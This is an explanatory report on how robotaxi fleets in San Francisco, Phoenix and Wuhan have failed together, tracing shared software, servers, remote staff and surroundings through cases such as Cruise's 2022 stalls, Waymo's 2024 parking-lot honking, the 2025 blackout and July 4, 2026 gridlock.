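# When robotaxi fleets fail together: San Francisco and Phoenix, 2022 to 2026

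## How a robotaxi fleet is run, and what its cars share

On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and Waymo driverless taxis stopped in intersections and traffic lanes, where some blocked others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith quotes Waymo's explanation that the cars had sent remote staff so many requests for confirmation at once that some answers came late.

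A robotaxi is a taxi with no human driver. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the onboard software and hardware that do all the driving. One company may run hundreds of these cars in a city as a single fleet. Human taxi drivers mostly make mistakes independently, since one driver's tiredness doesn't affect the others. Cars in the same fleet run copies of the same program and depend on the same servers, maps and staff, so a fault that stops one car may well stop others too. In a correlated failure, many cars fail in the same way, together or in succession, more often than they would from separate chance faults. The single fault or event that causes it is called the common cause, which in San Francisco that Saturday was the power cut.

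### The companies and their regulators

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. It opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with a California regulator, the state let the company charge for driverless rides in San Francisco in August 2023. From June 2024, anyone with the app could hail a car there.

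Its rival Cruise, which General Motors bought in 2016, began giving the public driverless rides in San Francisco in early 2022. It started charging fares that June and expanded to Phoenix in December. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and two days later the company halted its driverless service nationwide. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding robotaxis and shifted Cruise's work to driver-assistance systems for its own cars.

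Waymo's fleet kept growing in 2026. In a February letter to Senator Edward Markey, Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, wrote that the company had more than 3,000 cars in six cities. By October the service had reached 15 American metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026). When Waymo recalled its entire fleet in November, it had 4,488 cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) relays a report from the news site Semafor, based on unnamed sources, that Waymo plans to reach 20,000 cars by that date.

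Waymo says little about how many cars it keeps in each city. In September, Herger (2026) reported Bloomberg's estimates in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, which put more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area and more than 500 in Phoenix. The service areas are similar in size, at over 860 and over 900 square kilometers respectively. These figures are all minimums, so any ratio is rough, but San Francisco seems to have more than twice as many cars per square kilometer. A group of stopped cars is therefore more likely to block a street there.

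Three public bodies oversee robotaxis in California. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, regulates the safety of the vehicles themselves in every state by investigating defects and overseeing recalls. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether, where and in what conditions a company may run driverless cars on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry paying passengers in them and reviews its plan for keeping those passengers safe. Arizona has no equivalent of the DMV and CPUC permits. A company may run cars there without drivers once it files a written statement that they meet the state's conditions and a plan for how police should deal with them.

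In November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo cars from California's freeways after some had entered active construction zones, The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported. Waymo then took its cars off freeways nationwide, so the California decision also changed service in Phoenix. It also filed two software recalls with NHTSA. A software recall is a formal safety-defect filing whose remedy is new software. The cars can stay in service and receive the software through an over-the-air update, which the company sends by wireless network, without going back to a workshop.

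### One trip

A rider in San Francisco orders a car on a phone. Company servers handle dispatch, which means they pick a car, send it where it needs to go and track the trip. The car also carries detailed three-dimensional maps, prepared by the company, that mark features such as bus lanes and rail crossings.

Operating limits also come from outside the car. The limits that the DMV approved for Waymo in November 2025 allowed driving on all types of road, at any speed limit, at any hour, and in rain and fog, but excluded roads with widespread snow or ice. Waymo can set tighter limits at any time for "some or all" of its cars, based on time of day, weather or particular road features.

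Once the car is moving, the ADS handles every driving task that cannot wait, such as steering, braking and swerving around a cyclist. For some ambiguous scenes it sends a request to remote assistance, the company staff who provide information or suggest a path. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with oddly placed cones, where the car requests confirmation of which lane is closed. Before answering, an agent looks at live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the system has detected, and can rewind the video. In harder cases the agent proposes a lane or draws a whole path. The ADS checks the proposal against its sensor data and may reject it.

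Agents wait in a common pool rather than each watching a particular car. They take whichever request comes next and return to the pool, usually within seconds. McNamara wrote that the ADS resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent has answered. He wrote that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any moment, roughly half of them in the Philippines and the rest in the United States, which works out to one agent for more than forty cars. A senior American group, the Event Response Team, deals with collisions and police, and only its members could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Companies differ in what they allow remote staff to command a car to do.

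If the ADS cannot safely continue, it has to bring the car to a stop, preferably at the curb. This stopped state is called a minimal risk condition. The car may later set off again by itself. Otherwise, Waymo sends roadside staff or a tow truck, which is called vehicle retrieval. They have to get through any traffic the stopped car is helping to cause. Waymo's Event Response agents can also let a police officer switch the car to manual mode and drive it away.

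This account of who does what is mostly Waymo's own. An outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audited the remote assistance program in 2025 and, McNamara wrote, confirmed that it follows the industry's best practice for advising cars rather than driving them. But he declined to tell Senator Markey how often the cars send requests, calling the figure a trade secret. That figure would be the most useful one for judging how well the arrangement works when many cars need help at once. Markey's office, which had put the same questions to seven companies, called the role of remote assistance staff "important and little-understood".

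### Five things the cars have in common

The cars in a fleet share software, maps, operating limits, servers, network links, remote staff and surroundings. Each of these can make many cars fail together, but the mechanisms differ.

Every car runs its own copy of the software, so a software error is a defect the whole fleet shares. It can take effect without any failure at headquarters, and taking one car off the road leaves it in all the others. It appears wherever the right circumstances arise, perhaps in two cities a week apart. In December 2025, for example, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars with its fifth-generation ADS because they could slow or stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and then pass it anyway. One update can repair a whole fleet, but an inadequate repair also reaches every car. NHTSA reopened the matter in November 2026 because most of the violations under review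 came after Waymo said it had installed the fix in every affected car, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The agency had not yet decided whether the fix was at fault.

Updates to maps and operating limits go to every car. When one Waymo car runs into an unplanned road closure, the company can quickly route the rest of the fleet around it, an advantage over human drivers, who tend to find the barrier one by one. A mistake would spread just as fast. If staff marked the wrong street as closed, every car would avoid it, and if they marked a closed road as open, car after car could take the same bad route. A single correction to the shared information would fix the problem for the whole fleet.

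A single point of failure is one component whose loss stops everything that depends on it. A fleet with one dispatch server and no spare, for example, can't assign trips while that server is down. If the cars also need its signal to keep driving, they stop wherever they are. When Cruise cars stalled in clusters in San Francisco in June 2022, leaked messages pointed to a lost server connection. A mobile network can also be a single point of failure. Spare servers and a second network remove these weaknesses, provided one fault can't disable both the original and its backup. McNamara wrote that Waymo's cars can keep driving and find a place to pull over if they lose contact with remote staff. Smith wondered whether they can also switch between several cellular networks, but had not asked the company.

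All the cars also share the limited capacity of the remote staff. Waymo's staff work from four centers, in Arizona, Michigan and two Philippine cities, and if one goes down, another takes over its work. But seventy agents who take one request each can handle only seventy at a time, however many cars are waiting. Waymo sets staffing from past requests by city and time of day and from projected mileage, which is sensible unless a common cause makes many cars need help at once. From what he has observed across the industry, Smith suspects that companies also have poor systems for sorting and reassigning requests once these exceed capacity, and that delays can then grow much longer than the shortage of staff would explain. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors the load on its agents and will call in more of them, shift work between centers or cut the number of cars available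 to riders.

The last item, surroundings, lies outside the company. Cars in one city meet the same dead traffic signals, fog and parades. Human drivers do too, but some respond timidly and others pushily, which keeps a few lanes moving. A few hundred cars with the same software will tend to respond alike. They are also part of one another's surroundings, because a robotaxi that stops in a narrow street is an obstacle for the next one. Smith points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard for a system that treats each car as independent.

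On one day in December 2025, several of these shared dependencies affected Waymo's fleet in sequence. Waymo said its cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day and that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop. The software also occasionally sent agents a request for confirmation. These requests were harmless on a normal day, but with so many signals out, they piled up faster than agents answered them. By Waymo's account, no server or other single component failed.

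### Stopping in doubt and carrying on wrongly

A robotaxi can fail by stopping when its software cannot determine what to do, or by driving on when its software has chosen the wrong action. During the blackout, the cars mostly failed by stopping. The November 2026 recalls concerned cars that drove on. Waymo's cars could enter a closed freeway lane and continue along it, though Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from this. In another case, a car that had been following a police officer's directions had a collision after something briefly hid the officer from view.

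Remote assistance is much better suited to failures in which the car stops, because it starts with a request from the car. If the software misreads a closed lane as open, it may detect no ambiguity and so send no request. The agents don't monitor the cars, so they would have no cue to step in. Making the software quicker to stop and send a question would catch some of these errors, but it would also add to the queue of requests on a day like December 20.

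Stopping is not always safe, although the phrase "minimal risk condition" suggests it is. California's rules define the condition as "a low-risk operating condition" that a car resorts to when its automated driving system fails. Smith has argued for years that the definition in the main industry standard needs a minimum below which a stop does not count. The dispute affects how the cars are classified, because that standard requires a level 4 car to be able to reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a level 3 car may rely on a person to take over. Smith thinks a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it pauses in a live lane, in a way no human driver would, until a remote agent replies.

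People also discover the two kinds of failure differently. Anyone on the sidewalk can photograph a row of stopped cars, but a car that illegally passes a school bus is gone in seconds. People notice the pattern only if someone keeps count, as the school district in Austin, Texas, did when it documented 19 violations by Waymo cars.

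## Cruise cars that stalled in clusters, from witnesses and leaked messages

On the night of June 28, 2022, a bouncer named Sean Sinha photographed driverless Cruise cars blocking most of the road outside his bar on Gough Street in San Francisco. Leaked company messages later tied the jam to a lost server connection. Other leaked documents described an earlier outage, on May 18, when Cruise lost contact with its whole fleet.

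### The fleet-wide outage of May 18

The account of May 18 comes from internal Cruise documents that the magazine WIRED obtained. According to the local news site SFist's summary of WIRED's report, Cruise lost contact with all its cars for 20 minutes while they sat in the street. Staff could not see where the cars were, talk to the riders inside, or reach the fallback system that remote operators normally use to steer a stopped car to the side of the road. The cars and the fallback system failed at the same time, which suggests that both depended on the same component.

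Cruise maintained that its fallback systems had worked that night, while the documents described the remote system for moving stopped cars as unreachable. Both accounts could be true if Cruise meant the car's own routine for coming to a controlled stop, which could have worked even though the street stayed blocked.

Nobody outside the company seems to have recorded the outage on Wednesday, May 18. SFist illustrated it with a tweet about three Cruise cars blocking two lanes of Masonic Avenue, but the tweet was dated May 22 and described a Saturday night, so it must refer to a separate stall. The size of the "entire fleet" is also uncertain. Federal regulators estimated that Cruise had 242 cars that December, but that included cars with human supervisors on board.

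On May 19, the day after the outage, someone claiming to work at Cruise wrote to the CPUC, according to CBT News' *Anonymous whistleblower accuses GM-backed Cruise of chaotic safety culture*. *Cruise Robotaxi Whistleblower Claims Service Is Buggy, It Launched Too Early* (Nedelea, 2022) quotes the main passage. The writer said that cars regularly became stranded "individually or in clusters", often in traffic lanes where they could block emergency vehicles. According to the letter, staff could sometimes help the cars pull over remotely, but in some cases the fallback systems had failed too and the cars stayed in the lane until they were towed. The writer called each of these cases a "Vehicle Retrieval Event", or VRE.

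Journalists could not establish who wrote it. Smart Cities Dive reported that The Wall Street Journal had seen a copy but could not verify that the writer worked at Cruise. TechCrunch emailed the sender and had received no reply when The Detroit Bureau, a car industry news site, covered the story. The CPUC said it looks into such complaints to determine whether they are valid. Cruise responded that it was proud of its safety record and that several government agencies track and publish it.

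In August 2023, a Cruise executive told the CPUC that the company tracked stuck cars as "unexpected vehicle retrieval events or VREs", almost the same term used in the letter, which makes the writer's claim to be an insider more believable. The letter is weaker as confirmation of the leaked documents, even though both describe failed fallbacks, because WIRED drew on both and one person could have supplied them. The letter was also written the day after the outage, so the writer may have been describing that same outage.

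### The night of June 28

Sinha's account appears in the San Francisco Examiner's *Cruise driverless cars blocked traffic for hours Tuesday night* (2022). At around 10 p.m., he said, Cruise cars "started to flood down Gough", turned right onto Fulton Street and stopped. Soon there were more than 20. His photographs showed that two of Gough's three southbound lanes were impassable at one point. The first Cruise employee arrived after about 20 minutes, and staff moved the cars manually until after midnight. The employees' own double-parked cars took up more of the road.

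At about 12:30 a.m., someone else tweeted that four Cruise cars had idled through several light changes near Fell Street and Masonic Avenue. Other drivers were reversing off the block to get around them. WIRED reported that robotaxis in front and behind trapped two ordinary cars and a paratransit bus, which carries disabled passengers, near Golden Gate Park that night. This may have been the same jam, since Fell and Masonic is close to the park.

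The total in the internal messages was much larger. According to SFist's summary of WIRED, nearly 60 cars across the city became disabled over a 90-minute period after losing contact with a Cruise server. In its public statement, Cruise said only that an issue had "caused some of our vehicles to cluster together" and that no passengers had been affected. It did not mention the server or say how many cars were involved.

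| Cars | Place | Origin of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 60 | Whole city, over 90 minutes | Internal messages seen by WIRED, relayed by SFist |
| More than 20 | Gough and Fulton | Sinha, quoted by the San Francisco Examiner |
| At least 8 | Gough Street | An earlier report by SFist |
| About 6 | Gough and Fulton | The Detroit Bureau |
| 4 | Fell and Masonic | A deleted tweet, relayed by the San Francisco Examiner |
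| "Some" | Not stated | Cruise |

The figure of 60 covers the whole city and the figure of 20 a single corner, so the two are compatible. The counts for Gough and Fulton do conflict, ranging from about six to more than 20. Cars kept arriving while staff removed others, so the number could have depended on when each observer counted. Sinha was there and had photographs, which makes him a better source than The Detroit Bureau, whose report placed the event in July. But he was estimating, and the police told the Examiner that they had received no reports of either jam, so there is no police log to check his estimate against.

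Even by his count, witnesses can account for only about two dozen of the nearly 60 cars. The rest may have stopped on quiet streets, or only briefly. The messages also don't show how many cars were stopped at once. The summary could describe 60 cars stopping together for 90 minutes or 60 cars stopping one after another, and the first would be a much worse failure.

### From a lost link to a blocked street

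The likely sequence begins when a car loses its connection to the company's servers. The leaked messages are the evidence that this happened on June 28.

Cruise designed its cars to stop when they lost service from its internal systems, Cruise vice president Prashanthi Raman said at an August 2023 hearing, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Reporters' Transcript* (2023). She said state rules required this stopped state, the minimal risk condition described earlier. It is fairly safe to infer that the cars of 2022 followed the same rule. After another group of stalls in September 2022, Cruise spokesman Drew Pusateri said that cars that cannot safely proceed "stop and turn on their hazard lights", as quoted in Popular Science's *Self-driving cars keep causing traffic jams in San Francisco*.

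Where the car stops then determines whether the street stays open. San Francisco officials had warned the CPUC that Cruise cars seemed unable to pull over to the curb for passengers and double-parked in the travel lane instead. Cruise denied this. On June 28, the cars at Gough and Fulton stopped in traffic lanes.

Remote operators could normally move a stopped car, but only over a working connection. According to the leaked documents, they lost this ability on May 18. We infer that they also lost it on June 28, since employees had to go to Gough Street and move the cars themselves.

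Those employees then become the bottleneck. Pusateri said that Cruise crews had reached each of the September stalls within 20 minutes, which is also how long Sinha waited for the first employee. A quick arrival helps much less when there are 20 cars to clear. The crews worked from about 10:20 until after midnight, or at least 100 minutes, so by Sinha's numbers they cleared roughly one car every five minutes. The last car would have blocked the road for most of two hours.

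None of this explains why the cars gathered in one place. If every car had lost its connection to the server at the same instant, they would have stopped wherever they were, scattered across the city. Sinha saw cars keep arriving, so some could evidently still drive after the first had stopped.

The cars may have formed an ordinary queue, with one car stopping at the turn onto Fulton and others, still working, coming up behind it and waiting. This requires many cars to be taking the same route, which is plausible for a fleet with one dispatch system and one set of maps. Cruise was running a late-night service and may have been sending cars out for the evening at about 10 p.m. The failure may instead have misdirected the cars, for example by sending them all to one default destination. Cruise's statement that an issue "caused" cars to cluster is consistent with both explanations. The 90-minute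 spread in the messages fits a gradual loss of cars better than an instantaneous one, but it doesn't show whether the cars were queuing or had been misdirected.

The two problems need different fixes. A queue is partly a driving problem, and cars that could recognize a stalled car and turn off a block earlier would not add to it. Bad destinations would have to be corrected at the server, or the cars would need some way to reject them.

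### North Beach, August 2023

On August 10, 2023, the CPUC allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, with no limit on the size of its fleet. The next night, about ten Cruise cars stalled in North Beach, a neighborhood with narrow streets. NBC Bay Area described videos of nearly a dozen cars standing in the road or trying to maneuver out of tight spots. Fortune (2023) reported stalled cars on two streets, while San Francisco (2023) counted ten cars on three streets in a motion asking the CPUC to suspend the approval.

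Cruise first blamed a large festival, which it said had imposed "wireless bandwidth constraints" that delayed its connection to the cars. The festival, Outside Lands, was in Golden Gate Park, more than four miles from North Beach. Police confirmed that the crowds there had caused problems with cell service, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Cruise blames Outside Lands for driverless car traffic fiasco in San Francisco* (2023).

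Within days the company had changed its explanation. In the new version, reported in KTVU's *Outside Lands not to blame* (2023), a pedestrian had deliberately interfered with one car, which stopped and waited for instructions from a remote advisor. More pedestrians then got in its way, and other Cruise cars that were picking up or dropping off riders lined up behind it. Limited bandwidth slowed the advisors' guidance to several cars. Cruise said the cars were moving normally again after about 15 minutes.

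In this version the overloaded network made the jam worse but didn't start it. Cruise also told KTVU that its cars can keep driving without support from remote advisors and will try to pull off the road if the network has problems. A weak signal alone should therefore not stop a fleet, but it matters when a car has already stopped and needs an answer from an advisor. On a crowded evening, more cars end up in that position and the network is busier. Aaron Peskin, a San Francisco supervisor, thought the revision changed little, since Cruise still admitted that its remote staff could not reach the cars quickly enough to move them.

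Cruise may also have been short of field staff to retrieve cars. SFist (2023) reproduced a post by a witness who had heard on a radio scanner that all of Cruise's vehicle agents were busy and that help for North Beach would be late. This is hearsay, but Cruise did say that field teams had to move several cars near the festival because of the data lag and the crowds. Fortune reported that at one jam there, a police officer drove one Cruise car out of the way but could not get control of the others, and the street had to close. The festival seems to have strained the phone network, remote assistance and field crews at the same time, much as the 2025 blackout later overloaded Waymo's remote staff.

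San Francisco also cited Cruise's earlier explanation in the motion it filed on the afternoon of August 16, which called the stall a "fleet failure" that Cruise attributed to connectivity. KTVU published Cruise's new explanation that evening. People on the sidewalk could not have checked either explanation, because a car waiting for a delayed message looks like a car waiting for a pedestrian to move.

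### How often cars needed retrieving

The CPUC had asked both companies on August 7, three days before its vote, how often their cars got stuck. Raman said Cruise's field staff had retrieved stuck cars 177 times in San Francisco between January 1 and July 18, 2023, over almost 2.1 million driverless miles. A passenger was on board 26 of those times. She gave the rate as one retrieval per 11,500 miles and said it had improved to one per 30,000 miles in June.

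She also said that a retrieval with a passenger on board had happened once per 79,000 miles. Multiplying that figure by 26 gives about 2.05 million miles, essentially all the driverless miles Cruise drove, so her rate includes miles the cars drove empty. The rate per mile with passengers aboard must have been higher, and that is the rate a passenger would need to estimate the chance of getting stuck on a trip.

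Cruise attributed about 54 percent of the retrievals to product faults, such as problems with doors, windows and in-car tablets. Interference by the public, including slashed tires, accounted for 22 percent. In another 17 percent, overcautious remote assistance staff had told a car to stop too early. Only 7 percent, or about 12 retrievals, followed a loss of service from Cruise's internal systems, the category that would include a repeat of June 28.

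Those 12 retrievals took place over more than six months, whereas nearly 60 cars were disabled on one night in 2022. The two figures measure slightly different things, since some of the 60 may have restarted without a visit. Still, if Cruise classified its cases correctly, it had no server failure on that scale in the first half of 2023. The percentages don't show whether the retrievals were clustered. Twelve cars stranded on one night would be far worse for traffic than one car on each of twelve nights.

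Waymo counted 58 events between January 1 and June 30. It included only stops during service to public riders in which someone had to retrieve the car on the scene and other road users would probably not have expected it to stop where it did. Cruise's closest equivalent is its 26 retrievals with a passenger on board, less than half Waymo's count, over a slightly longer period. Cruise's total of 177, about three times Waymo's, also includes empty cars. Waymo gave its mileage only as hundreds of thousands of miles, so nobody could calculate a comparable rate.

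The companies reported short delays, averaging about 14 minutes for Cruise and 10 for Waymo. San Francisco objected that Cruise had not explained when it started counting. It might have started when the car stopped, or only when staff decided that someone had to retrieve it. The average could also be short despite some long blockages if most cases were easy. In about a quarter of Cruise's retrievals, the crew only had to clear something like debris from around the car, without touching the car itself, while about one percent ended with a tow truck. The letter writer's description of towed cars could therefore be accurate even though towing was rare.

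The results also depended on how Cruise searched its records. A keyword search of the 177 retrievals found two that involved San Francisco's first responders. A broader search of 168,000 encounters with emergency scenes found 17 encounters that included retrievals and that remote staff had failed to resolve.

The city had no complete count to compare with these. In *CPUC Status Conference*, their slides for the hearing, Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023) wrote that "SF doesn't know" how many unexpected stops had occurred. Members of the public and city workers had reported almost 600 incidents involving driverless cars, but that count covered both companies and included driving errors as well as stops. The officials thought it was a fraction of the true number. They had also looked for retrieval figures in Cruise's published answers to federal regulators, but the figures were redacted.

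### The federal inquiry

NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, had the power to demand the data the city lacked. On December 12, 2022, it opened an investigation into Cruise cars that braked too hard or became immobilized. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022), the document opening the case, lists the dangers of immobilized cars: passengers might have to get out in a traffic lane, other drivers might swerve into oncoming traffic or a bike lane to get past, and ambulances or fire engines might arrive late. The agency did not yet know how many cars had stalled. It had learned of the stalls from talks with Cruise, press reports and San Francisco's transport agencies, so the investigation relied partly on the same witnesses as the news stories.

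NHTSA closed the case twenty months later, after gathering information from Cruise and five other operators. It concluded in its *ODI Resume* (2024) that none of the immobilizations it reviewed had led to a crash or an injury, and that the risk depended heavily on where a car stopped and how visible its automatic hazard lights made it. In the braking half of the inquiry, NHTSA examined 7,632 hard-braking events and found that Cruise cars had contributed to ten crashes. Cruise filed a recall for the braking fault.

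This is the best official evidence on whether the stalls hurt anyone directly, and it favors Cruise. It is less informative about the clusters, because NHTSA published no count of immobilizations, did not separate single cars from groups and named no cause for any server failure. The agency's conclusion concerned crashes and injuries, and its closing summary does not mention delays to emergency vehicles, which it had named as a risk at the start.

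### Wuhan and the missing cause

The Cruise stalls were smaller than the one in Wuhan, China, on March 31, 2026, when at least 100 robotaxis belonging to the technology company Baidu stopped. Police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure". China then suspended new permits, a much faster and broader response than Cruise faced in 2022, when federal regulators did not open an inquiry until December and Cruise's cars kept running.

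A police statement is better evidence than a deleted tweet that the cars stopped for a shared reason, but it is hardly more informative about what that reason was. "System failure" could mean a crashed server, a faulty update or a broken network link, any of which could stop a hundred cars at once.

The underlying cause of the San Francisco stalls is also unknown. The leaked messages are more informative than the photographs because they trace the June 28 stalls to a common cause, a lost connection to a server, but they don't explain why the connection was lost. The server's hardware may have failed, in which case a spare machine could have taken over. Cruise may have installed faulty software on it, and a spare running the same software would have failed too. Or the server may have been working normally while the network in front of it was down. Cruise publicly called the June failure "an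 issue" and the September stalls a "technical issue", which doesn't distinguish among these causes. To do that, an investigator would need the server's logs and the time each car lost contact.

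## Waymo cars honking at each other in a parking lot, from residents' video

In the summer of 2024, Waymo cars kept a San Francisco neighborhood awake by honking at one another in a parking lot. Nothing had broken down, unlike in 2022, when a lost server connection stopped Cruise's cars. Waymo explained the cause within weeks, and a neighbor's livestream recorded what the cars did after each attempt to quiet them.

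### The lot at Second and Harrison

Waymo rented the lot, in the South of Market district, for its cars to wait and recharge between rides. Sophia Tung, a software engineer who lived next door, said the company took over part of it on July 28 and the rest later, according to The Verge's *A nightly Waymo robotaxi parking lot honkfest is waking San Francisco neighbors*. NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix* dates the honking from the same day. Christopher Cherry, another neighbor, recalled that it began with "a couple of honks here and there" and got worse as more cars came, as quoted in Ars Technica's *Self-driving Waymo cars keep SF residents awake all night* (2024).

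Residents gave NBC Bay Area videos of cars honking as they filed into the lot and tried to back into spaces. The noise usually peaked at about 4 a.m., when the lot filled up, and could last an hour. Randol White, who lived beside the lot, heard it at other times of day too. He told the Los Angeles Times, in *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking*, that he had no driver to complain to and that Waymo hadn't answered his messages. Waymo told reporters that it had found the cause and that its cars "may briefly honk" in its lots, though White disputed the word "briefly".

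Tung began her livestream on August 5, with two cameras running around the clock. She used a spare mini PC and put a cereal box around one webcam to cut the glare. She filmed from the 13th floor, according to The Star's *Her livestream of honking robotaxis got Waymo to fix them* (2024). Most robotaxi videos are filmed on phones after the trouble has started. Tung's cameras also recorded the quiet hours, so viewers could see whether a fix had worked. They missed the first eight days of honking, so the account of how it began depends on what neighbors remembered.

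### One rule in every car

Waymo had recently added a software feature to prevent low-speed collisions, which it described as "honking if other cars get too close while reversing toward us", Marcus reported in *San Francisco residents fed up with self-driving cars that won’t stop honking* (2024). This is sensible on a street, where the horn can alert a driver who is backing out of a space and hasn't noticed the Waymo behind. Waymo said the feature had worked well in the city, but it hadn't expected it to go off so often in its own lots.

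Suppose three Waymo cars, A, B and C, stand nose to tail in a tight lot. A backs toward a space and comes close to B, so B honks. If B then backs up to make room, it comes close to C, and C honks. C may have to back up too, toward any car behind it. Any car in the lot can both honk and cause another to honk. The honking can spread without commands from headquarters or messages between the cars, because each car responds to what its own sensors detect.

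The horn is also useless between Waymos in the lot. Vishay Nihalani, a Waymo product director, said honking helps prevent collisions with distracted human drivers. But Waymo's cars watch in all directions, so the car backing up had presumably detected the other one before it honked. On a street, the human driver's reaction usually ends the honking, while in the lot it could continue for as long as cars kept backing up.

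Crowding makes this much worse. A honk requires a reversing car with a Waymo behind it. If, say, one car in fifty on a street is a Waymo, a reversing driver will rarely have one behind, but in the lot the car behind is always a Waymo. Three cars can form six pairs of a reversing car and a honking car, and thirty can form 870. Only cars close to each other count, so the real number is far lower, but it still rises quickly as a lot fills. This fits what Cherry heard and Tung's observation that the honking escalated when the cars "bunched up" or a line backed up into the street.

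Each car behaved as programmed. A test with one Waymo and one human driver would not have revealed the problem, which appears only when several cars with the same rule meet.

### The fixes, in order

By August 14 Waymo had updated the software, which apparently stopped the mass honking. Marcus reported that the livestream that morning showed scores of cars moving around each other without it. heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night* describes a recording from 4:04 a.m. in which the cars still drove around chaotically but didn't honk.

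The update didn't stop the honking. Tung said in The Verge's *Waymo’s robotaxi depot is still honking its San Francisco neighbors awake* that on the first night after the update, several cars missed the lot and drove into a cul-de-sac next to her building, where they backed up and started honking. Waymo quickly "disabled the cul de sac completely", in her words, presumably by taking it off the routes the cars could use. It also held an ice cream social for the neighbors. It is unclear why the cars missed the lot. The update may have changed more than the horn, or the timing may have been a coincidence.

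After a couple of quiet days, the honking came back on the weekend of August 17. So many cars returned at once that a line formed on the public street outside the lot. One car reversed toward those waiting behind it, and the next car honked and backed up, which set off a third. TechCrunch's *The Waymo robotaxi honking problem has been resolved for real this time* dates this to 4 a.m. on Saturday, while The Verge's account implies Sunday, a discrepancy that anyone with the recording could resolve.

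The Verge's reporter suspected that the first update applied only inside the lot, which would explain both relapses. On Monday, August 19, Nihalani appeared on Tung's livestream to apologize and answer questions, and TechCrunch reported that Waymo had issued another patch. The Star reported that the honking had stopped by September after lasting two and a half weeks. The relapse came nearly three weeks after July 28, so that figure probably leaves out either the mild beginning or the last weekend.

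Neither TechCrunch nor NewsNation described what the later patch changed. If it only extended the quiet zone to the street outside, the same chain of honking could start anywhere else Waymos lined up. A rule that kept Waymos from honking at each other would remove the cause.

The livestream showed when the honking peaked and that it came back after Waymo had announced a fix. Residents also identified the trigger, since the horns followed cars backing up. But they couldn't have learned by watching that the honking rule was new, what distance set it off, or that the cars were not signaling to one another electronically. They had to take Waymo's word for the cause, although the relapses fit its explanation well. The cameras covered only one lot, so they couldn't show whether other depots had the same problem.

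### Three cars nose to nose

Identical cars can also stop in response to each other. On December 6, 2025, someone filmed three Waymos standing nose to nose on a narrow residential street in San Francisco, with human drivers stuck behind them. Hoodline's *Robotaxi Showdown Traps Drivers on Quiet San Francisco Block* (2025) describes two cars that appear to touch and a third that rolls up, pauses and stops.

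The cars may have been stuck because each was following a rule to wait until the other moved. Human drivers get out of this situation when one loses patience or waves the other through. But Waymo may also want its cars to stay put after a contact until staff have checked them, in which case only the third car was waiting for the others. A viewer couldn't tell from a phone video which explanation is right.

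### The night of July 4, 2026

In 2026, video again showed long lines of Waymos, this time in and around the Presidio, a large park beside the Golden Gate Bridge. San Francisco had launched its Fourth of July fireworks from the bridge, and more than 100,000 people came to watch, according to KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026). The common cause, a crowd and closed roads, was outside the company, as it was when floods stopped Waymo cars that November.

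Human drivers got stuck too, and some reported being at a standstill after 1:30 a.m., according to KTVU's *Gridlock, fog frustrate many in San Francisco on July 4*. A woman told KQED that her city bus had covered less than one block in 45 minutes. Kucera (2026) wrote in *Lack of Good Transit is the Real Culprit* that the transit agency's express shuttles were full and caught in traffic by 8:45 p.m., fifteen minutes before the show.

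At 9 p.m., as the fireworks began, 66 percent of Uber's drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 miles an hour or slower, according to SFist's *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (2026). Uber, a Waymo competitor, supplied the figure in an email blaming Waymo for blocking key roads, but the figure doesn't show who had blocked the drivers. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reported that Lurie wrote to the state that Waymo's cars were struggling even before the fireworks and had stopped in traffic lanes by the end.

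Waymo said "extreme traffic congestion" had disrupted "several" of its cars. It told KQED that many drove away when the traffic cleared, but others ran out of charge while idling and needed a tow. In a statement to NBC News, quoted in *Waymo robotaxis disabled and towed during San Francisco's July 4 gridlock* (Alvarez, 2026), Waymo also blamed "unplanned road closures". The bridge closure, at least, should have been predictable, because the city was launching fireworks from the bridge.

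Tow trucks then got caught in the same jam, and some removals took three to four hours, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. Mission Local's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026) adds that stalled robotaxis were blocking the trucks. Each car that ran out of battery made the jam longer, which drained the batteries of the cars still waiting in it.

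At the corner of Lake and Arguello, a line of Waymos stayed behind a disabled Waymo instead of driving around it, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report relayed in SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). Human drivers waited behind them at first, then realized that the robotaxis weren't moving and overtook them one by one. Sam Gebler, the head of the firefighters' union, said that when the first car in a line doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights", and that he had seen this happen before.

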